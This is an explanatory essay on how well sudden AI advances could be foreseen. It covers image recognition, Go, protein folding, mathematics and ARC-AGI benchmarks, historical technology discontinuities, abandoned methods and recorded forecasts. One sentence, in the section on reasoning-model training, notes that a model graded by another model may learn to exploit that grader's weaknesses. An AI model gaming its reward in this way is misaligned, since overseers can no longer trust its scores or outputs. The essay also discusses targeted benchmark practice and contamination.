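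| Training hardware | 2 graphics cards, 6 days | 50 graphics chips, about 4 weeks | 128 chip cores, about 11 days |
| Lead over earlier trend | 3 to 7 years | 4 years or more on one machine | 1 to 6 years |

In autumn 2011, an observer of image recognition could have known about the method and the data. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland were training convolutional networks on graphics cards, and that summer they won a contest to recognise traffic signs, making fewer errors than people. ImageNet was open to anyone. But traffic signs come in a few dozen standard designs, and there was no public evidence that the method would work for 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

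A year before the Fan Hui match, neither of the two papers on using deep networks to predict Go moves had appeared. An observer would have known that such networks had transformed image recognition, and that search programs were limited by their lack of Go knowledge. By December 2014 there was good reason to think Coulom's date was too late. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. That was a much better estimate than ten years, but still a loose one, since DeepMind was only months from achieving it.

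The trend in scores was a useful warning only for proteins. In image recognition and Go, progress had been slowing, so a forecaster who extended the latest scores would have expected the advance later, just as it was about to happen. The better clue was that a method had recently worked on a neighbouring problem. For proteins, the 2018 contest had shown that scores were rising faster because of DeepMind's work. AlQuraishi had also published a network that went directly from sequence to structure, although it was less accurate than the best existing methods. A forecaster in late 2019 could have expected another large gain without knowing AlphaFold 2's design.

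These clues are easier to pick out in hindsight, because rival methods had promising results too. In June 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win, Google researchers described a network with a billion connections that had learned from unlabelled video images, using 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. It correctly classified 15.8% of the images in a harder version of ImageNet with about 20,000 categories, which was a record. Google's project used more hardware than AlexNet, so a forecast based on hardware would have favoured it. But for the next several years, most of the progress in image recognition came from networks trained on labelled images, as AlexNet was, although many researchers in 2012 had thought that learning from unlabelled images was the way forward.

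## Which sudden advances came in mathematics and abstract puzzles after 2021?

In 2021 language models were bad at mathematics and at puzzles where the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule. Scores on tests of both skills stayed near zero for a while and then rose, often within months, to above 50% and sometimes to nearly 100%. Outsiders know less about what caused these advances than about what caused AlexNet's or AlphaGo's, because the leading developers now publish little about their methods.

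### Competition problems, 2021 and 2022

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can check. A computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics solved 40% of a sample of 20 problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The best language model solved 6.9% of the test problems.

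Larger models did only slightly better. Among GPT-2 models trained on mathematics exercises, the score rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the number of parameters went from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion. That is about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a score of 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to around 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that relying on bigger models alone was impractical and that strong results would probably need new algorithms. Making the models write out their steps before answering lowered their scores.

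One of their results suggested a different remedy. After training on a large collection of exercises, the smallest model did about as well as a model 130 times its size that had not been trained on them.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took this much further in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They created Minerva by continuing the training of Google's PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. They also had Minerva solve each problem many times and give the most common final answer, which helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

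| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so on this test training on the technical text improved results more than a sixtyfold increase in model size did. The top score was also far above what forecasters had expected for 2022.

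Hendrycks and colleagues were right that scale alone was impractical, but their estimate of the parameters needed was far too high. Between its two larger versions, PaLM gained 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, it would have needed about 2 × 10¹⁸ parameters to reach 40%, about four million times as many as it had but nearly 17 orders of magnitude fewer than they had estimated the year before. Their call for new algorithms is harder to judge. Minerva had the same architecture as PaLM and was also trained to predict the next token. Its developers named the training text as their main novelty, and other researchers had already published the voting method.

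Minerva's developers checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They searched its training text for 100 problems that it had solved with high confidence and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems made no consistent difference to its accuracy.

### How developers train a reasoning model

The next large rise came with reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI did not publish its recipe for o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and described a working recipe whose main steps are simple.

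Training starts from an ordinary language model, often one already trained to imitate some written-out solutions. The developer gives it a problem with a known answer, and the model generates a batch of solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average reward for the batch. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The developer repeats this process with many problems.

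A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits such as checking a result or trying another approach become more common during training because solutions that contain them are more often correct. DeepSeek trained an experimental model without any example solutions. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer and its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

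If all eight solutions are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one right answer in 7.7% of batches of eight. With a 0.01% chance, it will do so in fewer than 0.1% of batches. The method therefore needs a fairly capable model to begin with.

Two years before o1, a language model could already solve most MATH problems if given enough attempts. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of them on the first attempt and 84.5% at least once in 256 attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the second figure was still above 68% after excluding answers that were right despite faulty reasoning. In hindsight, this gap showed how much a training method could gain by making a model's good solutions more common, but it gave no indication of whether anyone would soon find a stable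 way to do so.

Checkable answers matter because a program can mark millions of attempts at almost no cost. Judging a short story requires either people, who are slow and expensive, or another model, whose weaknesses the model in training may learn to exploit. The large gains in mathematics and the tiny ones in creative writing fit this explanation. But Epoch AI also found little gain on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, although a program can easily check a location. Developers may have put less effort into that task. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

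A model can also reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Among Minerva's correct answers to a sample of MATH problems, about 8% rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, and at the hardest level about 30% did. Such flaws matter more when the task is to write a proof.

### From the Olympiad to research mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The contest has six problems and requires full proofs. The systems wrote their proofs in formal languages such as Lean, so a program could verify every step. Experts first had to translate the problems into these languages, and the systems then ran for two to three days.

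A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier for an experimental model, graded by former medallists. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) notes that the best publicly available model had just scored 13 on the same problems, even though its testers selected from 32 attempts.

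Neither company has published enough to explain the difference of 22 points. Google said it used new reinforcement learning techniques, a collection of high-quality solutions, some general hints, and "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several approaches at once and combines them. OpenAI's researchers mentioned new general-purpose techniques and much longer computation. Their model worked on problems for hours, compared with seconds for o1.

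According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people at OpenAI did the work in two months and applied reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to check. How they rewarded a proof without a formal checker isn't public. The small team and short schedule suggest they relied heavily on a training system OpenAI already had. An OpenAI researcher said the same system had produced the company's new agent and its entry in a programming contest.

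Ordinary models took longer to become reliable at this level. *MathNet* (2026) contains 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on them, and GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

Epoch AI created a harder test, FrontierMath, in 2024 because models were close to the maximum scores on older ones. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and leading models at first solved fewer than 2%. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer did several weeks of research and reduced it to one question whose answer a program could check. The best model scored about 5% at launch, and later that year GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in a single run. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese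 technology press. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. After OpenAI reported errors, Epoch AI audited the problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model's score rose, while the rankings stayed much the same. If the marking program had rejected right answers to all 19 faulty problems, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original set. The corrections therefore raised the final score, but they explain little of the improvement since launch, because the best model at that time could solve only two or three problems.

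Even a research-level question can have a shortcut to its answer. The few solutions at launch relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Their rules differ, so memorising old puzzles should help little.

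According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it scored 87.5%.

At the pace of those earlier language models, a gain of 70 points would have taken more than half a century. Specialised programs had already scored much higher than those models. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20%, and during 2024 entrants raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, partly by adjusting a small model's parameters to the examples in each puzzle before it answered. o3 was ahead of those programs by about one year's progress at the 2024 rate. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the contest strictly limited computing power and used a different set of hidden puzzles.

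ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same grids but harder rules. Several rules may interact, or the way a rule applies may depend on context. The designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every combination of simple operations, and confirmed that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. By July 2026 leading models were scoring above 90%, and OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 95.0%.

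ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and loses marks for using many more actions than people need. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

OpenAI's announcement gives Astra 99.9%, from a run with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game, stores its earlier moves and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model. OpenAI's run used the company's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. OpenAI says that it changed two settings to reflect real use and did not design them for this test. That may well be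 true, and customers could benefit from the same features. But the same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference measures the effect of the surrounding software. Only the 62.7% from the standard harness can be compared with the scores from March and July.

### Better training or longer answers

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain, with a range of 1 to 100. The method ignores other improvements that developers made at the same time, and nobody outside OpenAI is sure which conventional model to compare o3 with. Still, a gain of that size for little extra training compute is strong evidence that the first recipe for reasoning models was a real change of method.

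The philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the data in October 2025 and disputed Epoch AI's even split of the gains between better training and longer answers. To measure the effect of training, Epoch AI had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning switched off, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably its predecessor. Even without extended reasoning, the newer model wrote answers two to three times as long. Ord plotted scores against answer length and measured how far the older model's score fell below the newer model's line at the same length. He attributed that difference to training and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

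| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's comparison at equal length is the better measurement, although it rests on the same single pair of models. It matters for cost because customers pay for the extra length of every answer. But the table doesn't mean that a developer could have gotten four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics without the new training, because the older model had no productive way to write an answer 30 times as long. In 2021, writing out the steps made models worse. In 2022, Minerva used extra computation to improve its scores by voting among many attempts, but on MATH, 64 attempts already gave 97% of the accuracy that far more attempts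 could reach. Reasoning training removed much of that limit. On Ord's figures, each tenfold increase in answer length then added about 19 points on the hardest MATH problems. By 2025, a forecaster could draw a line through scores at different lengths and ask how much computation customers would pay for.

It is unknown how much of the rise since then came from better methods and how much from more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributed GPT-5's modest training compute to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training on a smaller model, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra's pre-training. OpenAI credits years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The split is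 also unknown for ARC-AGI-2, where several companies went from almost nothing to over 90% in 14 months and none has published enough detail for an outsider to reproduce its result.

### Practising for the test

Targeted training data may explain part of these gains. Developers know which tests attract attention, and they can buy or generate similar problems. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically marked tasks. The article's author thinks this preparation makes progress look only slightly faster than it is, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

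The objection is strongest for the early results. Most of Minerva's gain came from training on mathematical text, as its developers acknowledged. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 it tested in 2024 had trained on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were hidden, but this training makes o3's improvement over GPT-4o harder to interpret. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% of ARC-AGI-2. Either the new puzzles were much harder for machines, or part of the earlier success was specific to the old ones.

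FrontierMath results were open to more direct suspicion because OpenAI funded the test and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. The model therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned the answers. These results rest on few solved problems, predate Astra, and can't rule out practice on similar problems.

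New problems are a better check. In cybersecurity, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes a drop from 100% on a test built from known software flaws to 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder, but a 61-point drop is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on old problems.

If targeted practice can fix a weakness, the timing of the improvement depends on when developers decide to work on it, not on a discovery or a trend in compute. Outsiders may find that decision easier to predict than a new idea, because companies tend to work on whatever they score badly on in the best-known tests.

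In mathematics the cleanest test is a problem that nobody has solved, since no model can have practised on its solution. In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems from a pre-release version of Astra, at a cost of about $2,000 in computation. These results are hard to attribute to practice for a benchmark, but OpenAI also tried other major problems and failed, without saying how many. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős* and gave each of five models $300 per problem to find a proof that a computer could verify. Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The set may understate what the models can do, because it excludes problems that earlier AI systems had solved before August. Even so, Astra is much less dependable on open problems than its 97.6% on Tier 4 might suggest.

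Some of the ten results did not need Astra. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also proved one of them, the existence of non-sofic groups, once people thought to ask. The older models may have had that ability for months before anyone noticed.

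## How common are sudden advances, and how many expected ones never came?

AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are well known because they worked, so forecasters can't use a list of them to estimate how often sudden advances happen. They need a broader set of technologies, including many that never advanced suddenly, and a record of ideas that once looked just as promising but disappointed. Nobody has a complete record of either for AI, but AI Impacts has counted sudden advances in older technologies, and several once-celebrated AI methods are now old enough to judge.

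### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change by asking friends and strangers online, offering a cash bounty, and searching for graphs with sudden rises (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They then pursued the cases with usable historical data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends examined as both 37 and 38, while the project's main page gives 38.

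The size of a jump is the number of years by which it came early. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the calculation is

years early = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

Superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough, are a good example. The first, mercury, discovered in 1911, works below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record temperature had reached 35 K, an average rise of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO raised it to 93 K. At the old rate, that 58-degree rise would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts YBCO as 140 years early.

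How many years of progress the 58-degree jump represents depends heavily on which earlier rate is used. From 1986 onwards the record rose by an average of 5.7 K a year, and at that rate the jump is only about ten years' progress. Nobody in 1986 could have known the new rate, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. But the 35 K material of 1986, a surprising new ceramic, had just broken that limit. A forecaster who took it as the first of a new class would have been much less surprised by the jump the following year.

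The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make a departure from it remarkable. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress.

| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
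| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
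| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps disappear when measured differently. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton (both in 2014 dollars), so the bomb may not have been an advance in explosive power per dollar. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

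Not all ten sudden advances came from new methods. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, writes that many records for ships and buildings fell mainly because someone had the means and the desire to build something huge. Grace suspects much the same of the Paris Gun, which may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Excluding the pyramid, the ship, the gun and the bridge leaves six of the ten.

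### How far the count applies to AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. Trends averaged 0.001 of these jumps per year, and the jumps supplied 14% of the average trend's total progress. AI Impacts says it picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figures are only a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

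Even at a rate as low as 0.1% a year, someone watching 100 independent trends would expect to see a jump of this size about once a decade. AI has hundreds of benchmarks, though few have a long enough history to calculate a hundred-year jump.

A threshold measured in years is also hard to reach in a fast-moving field. If training compute grows fivefold a year, ten years of growth is a factor of nearly ten million. The Transformer's estimated 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute would equal less than four years' growth, so the most important change of method in recent AI would miss even the lower threshold of ten years. The absence of large jumps by AI Impacts' definition is therefore weak evidence that new methods matter little. Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI: image recognition, where AlexNet fell short of ten years, and computer chess, where ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to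 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Product features had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, counting those that were not robust, while all other measures had 0.7. This is probably because builders seldom try to maximise a single feature, which leaves room for a jump when someone does. If so, jumps in AI should be more common in neglected skills than in the scores that every company is already trying to raise.

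Some jumps could have been predicted from gradual trends in another measure. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than ships. Grace thinks an observer could have foreseen the jump in crossing speed from ballistic missiles in the same way, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Reasoning models may be a partial parallel in AI, since developers could not train them until language models were capable enough.

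### A broader sample, and an argument about money

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. For most of them, he read the Wikipedia article and used his own judgement. He decided that 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, aluminium and radar.

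Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating how common jumps are, but his measurements are much rougher. Of the eight technologies both projects studied, he rated seven as plausibly having had a big jump, while AI Impacts found jumps in only three. He guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. For AI he raised the estimate to 30%, with a yearly chance of about 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps at all. He said he had no principled way to make that adjustment.

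One objection was that several of his big jumps happened where few people had been trying to make progress. For example, hardly anyone was working to speed up car production before Henry Ford, because cars had only just become commercially viable. AI now attracts heavy investment, which tends to use up the easy improvements early. The objection seems right for the measures that companies target, but weaker for abilities that nobody yet knows how to improve.

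Sempere also remarked that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models, and readers disputed whether a jump caused by a surge of spending should count. One argued that OpenAI had followed a known scaling law, so any jump in the results came from a jump in investment, and believed the same was true of AlphaGo. Investment can be modelled in advance. The same reader calculated that a secret five-year American project costing $1 trillion, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead of the compute trend. Another reader replied that several of the jumps AI Impacts had identified also came from surges of spending, and that a sudden gain in an important ability matters even if the average loss stays on trend.

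Someone who has to live with the result has reason to count every jump, but for predicting new methods, it is better to leave out jumps caused by money. It can be hard to tell whether money or a discovery caused a jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* proposes that the money came because physicists, who mostly believed from about 1939 that a bomb was plausible, could already see how large the jump would be, which would mean that the discovery caused the spending.

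### Revolutions that did not arrive

In 1982 Japan announced a ten-year national project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the project promised a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands. *Aim of the Project*, the project's own statement, gave a more technical plan based on logical inference, which the planners saw as the central function of future computing. They would store knowledge as facts and rules, write programs in a logic-based language, and build parallel machines that could draw many inferences at once. American companies, afraid of falling behind, formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began its own large programme.

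Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a *New York Times* report from June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals. The government was offering the software free to anyone. The report attributed the outcome to a shift in the computer industry, which had made an approach that seemed wise in 1982 look wrong by 1992.

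Shapiro (1992), a supporter of logic programming who evaluated the project that same month, thought instead that it had met its technological goals. In his view, it had shown that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives, partly because its applications were developed in an artificial setting rather than by people who needed them. The project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, and logic programming survives in specialised uses. But the systems that now hold conversations learned from text rather than from a base of logical rules supplied by people.

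Capsule networks were famous for a much shorter time. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published a working version in 2017. Hinton had long argued that convolutional networks discard too much information about where the parts of an object are. A capsule is a group of units that represents whether a part is present and how it is positioned. Each capsule predicts the position of the whole object, and the network strengthens the connections between capsules whose predictions agree. Researchers hoped such a network would need fewer examples and recognise objects from unfamiliar angles.

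Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%, and were good at separating digits that overlapped. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6%, while the best convolutional networks were below 4%. Later attempts to apply capsules to large photographs were disappointing. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that existing chips and software were badly suited to the design, so it had never been fairly tested at scale. Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues argued in 2023 that the method itself was at fault, because many capsules stop contributing during training. Hinton used the idea of agreement between parts again in GLOM, a design he proposed in 2021, but capsules did not replace the standard methods.

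In 2014, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced neural Turing machines, networks that read from and write to a separate memory, much as a computer does. The hope was that such networks could learn simple programs from examples. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, one could copy much longer sequences, while an LSTM failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20. A successor in 2016 could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. But these networks were slow and hard to train, and they never became a standard tool.

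A neural Turing machine finds something in its memory by comparing a query with every stored item and weighting the items by similarity. This is close to the Transformer's attention mechanism. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had published a similar mechanism for translation a few weeks earlier, so the credit is shared. A forecaster who bet on searchable memory in 2014 would have been right that the component would matter but wrong about which architecture would use it.

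State-space models are a more recent alternative to the Transformer, and it is too early to call them a failure. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced at the end of 2023. Like an LSTM, it carries forward a memory of fixed size, but its updates are simple enough to compute in parallel during training. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles Mamba's computation but quadruples the number of comparisons in standard attention. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size, and some people expected such models to replace the Transformer.

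A state-space model has a fixed-size memory, so it can't hold every detail of a long text. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained state-space models and Transformers with eight billion parameters on the same data. The pure state-space models did worse at tasks such as looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt, but a hybrid that used attention in only 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Several developers have since released hybrids. So far, state-space layers have been a useful substitute for most attention layers because they need less computation, but they haven't replaced attention entirely.

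### The odds for an idea and for a weakness

These four were chosen because they fell short of expectations, so they don't show how often promising methods fail, just as AlexNet doesn't show how often they succeed. They do show that a method can produce impressive early results and still disappoint. Korzekwa finds that the first version of a technology that later succeeds is usually almost useless, and that experts tend to disagree about which methods will work right up to the advance. He gives only about even odds that all of his patterns will hold up. If he is right about these two, a method that works only on small problems could turn out like the Transformer or like capsule networks, and specialists may not be able to tell which.

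Any one promising idea probably has a low chance of producing a large shift. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers publish 20 ideas in a decade that look as good as capsules did, and two of them produce large shifts. Each idea then has a 10% chance. Someone who gave each idea a 50% chance would expect ten large shifts.

A weakness is more likely to be fixed than any single idea for fixing it is to work, because researchers may try several methods and only one has to succeed. Language models made conversation with a computer possible about 40 years after Japan's announcement. The Transformer gave networks a practical way to look things up in a long text only three years after the first neural Turing machine. In both cases a method other than the favoured one achieved the goal, but the first wait was more than ten times as long as the second.

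If ten ideas address the same weakness and each has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten need the same missing ingredient, such as an easy way to grade answers, that chance falls towards 10%.

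## Did forecasters and researchers see the advances coming?

Odds like these are easy to set once everyone knows which ideas worked. Forecasts recorded beforehand, with dates and probabilities, are a fairer test, and several groups have collected them since 2021. Most of these forecasts underestimated AI progress, by the widest margins in mathematics.

### A forecast of 12.7%

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH and three other benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. They predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews two years of results.

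| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they began, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they predicted progress even that fast.

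Google released Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the day someone checks it.

The forecasters' errors may be partly due to low prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, and to Hypermind's software, which sometimes limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would pass 50% by 2026, and Minerva passed that score in 2022.

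Forecasts improved after Minerva's results. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. He was slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the record reached 69.6%, and somewhat too pessimistic about MMLU. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, had very similar numbers. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but were again far off on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published advances would already give about 74.2%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

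### The 2022 tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers when it was written. It gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

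| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists may partly have been unlucky, and their four errors were not independent, because all four outcomes depended on the same general improvement in language models. The superforecasters' errors are harder to excuse. In the first round, around the time of Minerva's release, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and the record passed that level a year early.

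Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat that rule. The institute attributes the rule's success partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly. A benchmark score near zero may change quickly.

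### Eight per cent against sixteen

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Neither expected it to happen, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so by the usual rule for updating beliefs the gold-level results of 2025 favoured him by two to one. Had no AI succeeded, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one (0.92 divided by 0.84). One reader thought that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility on this evidence would be far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question.

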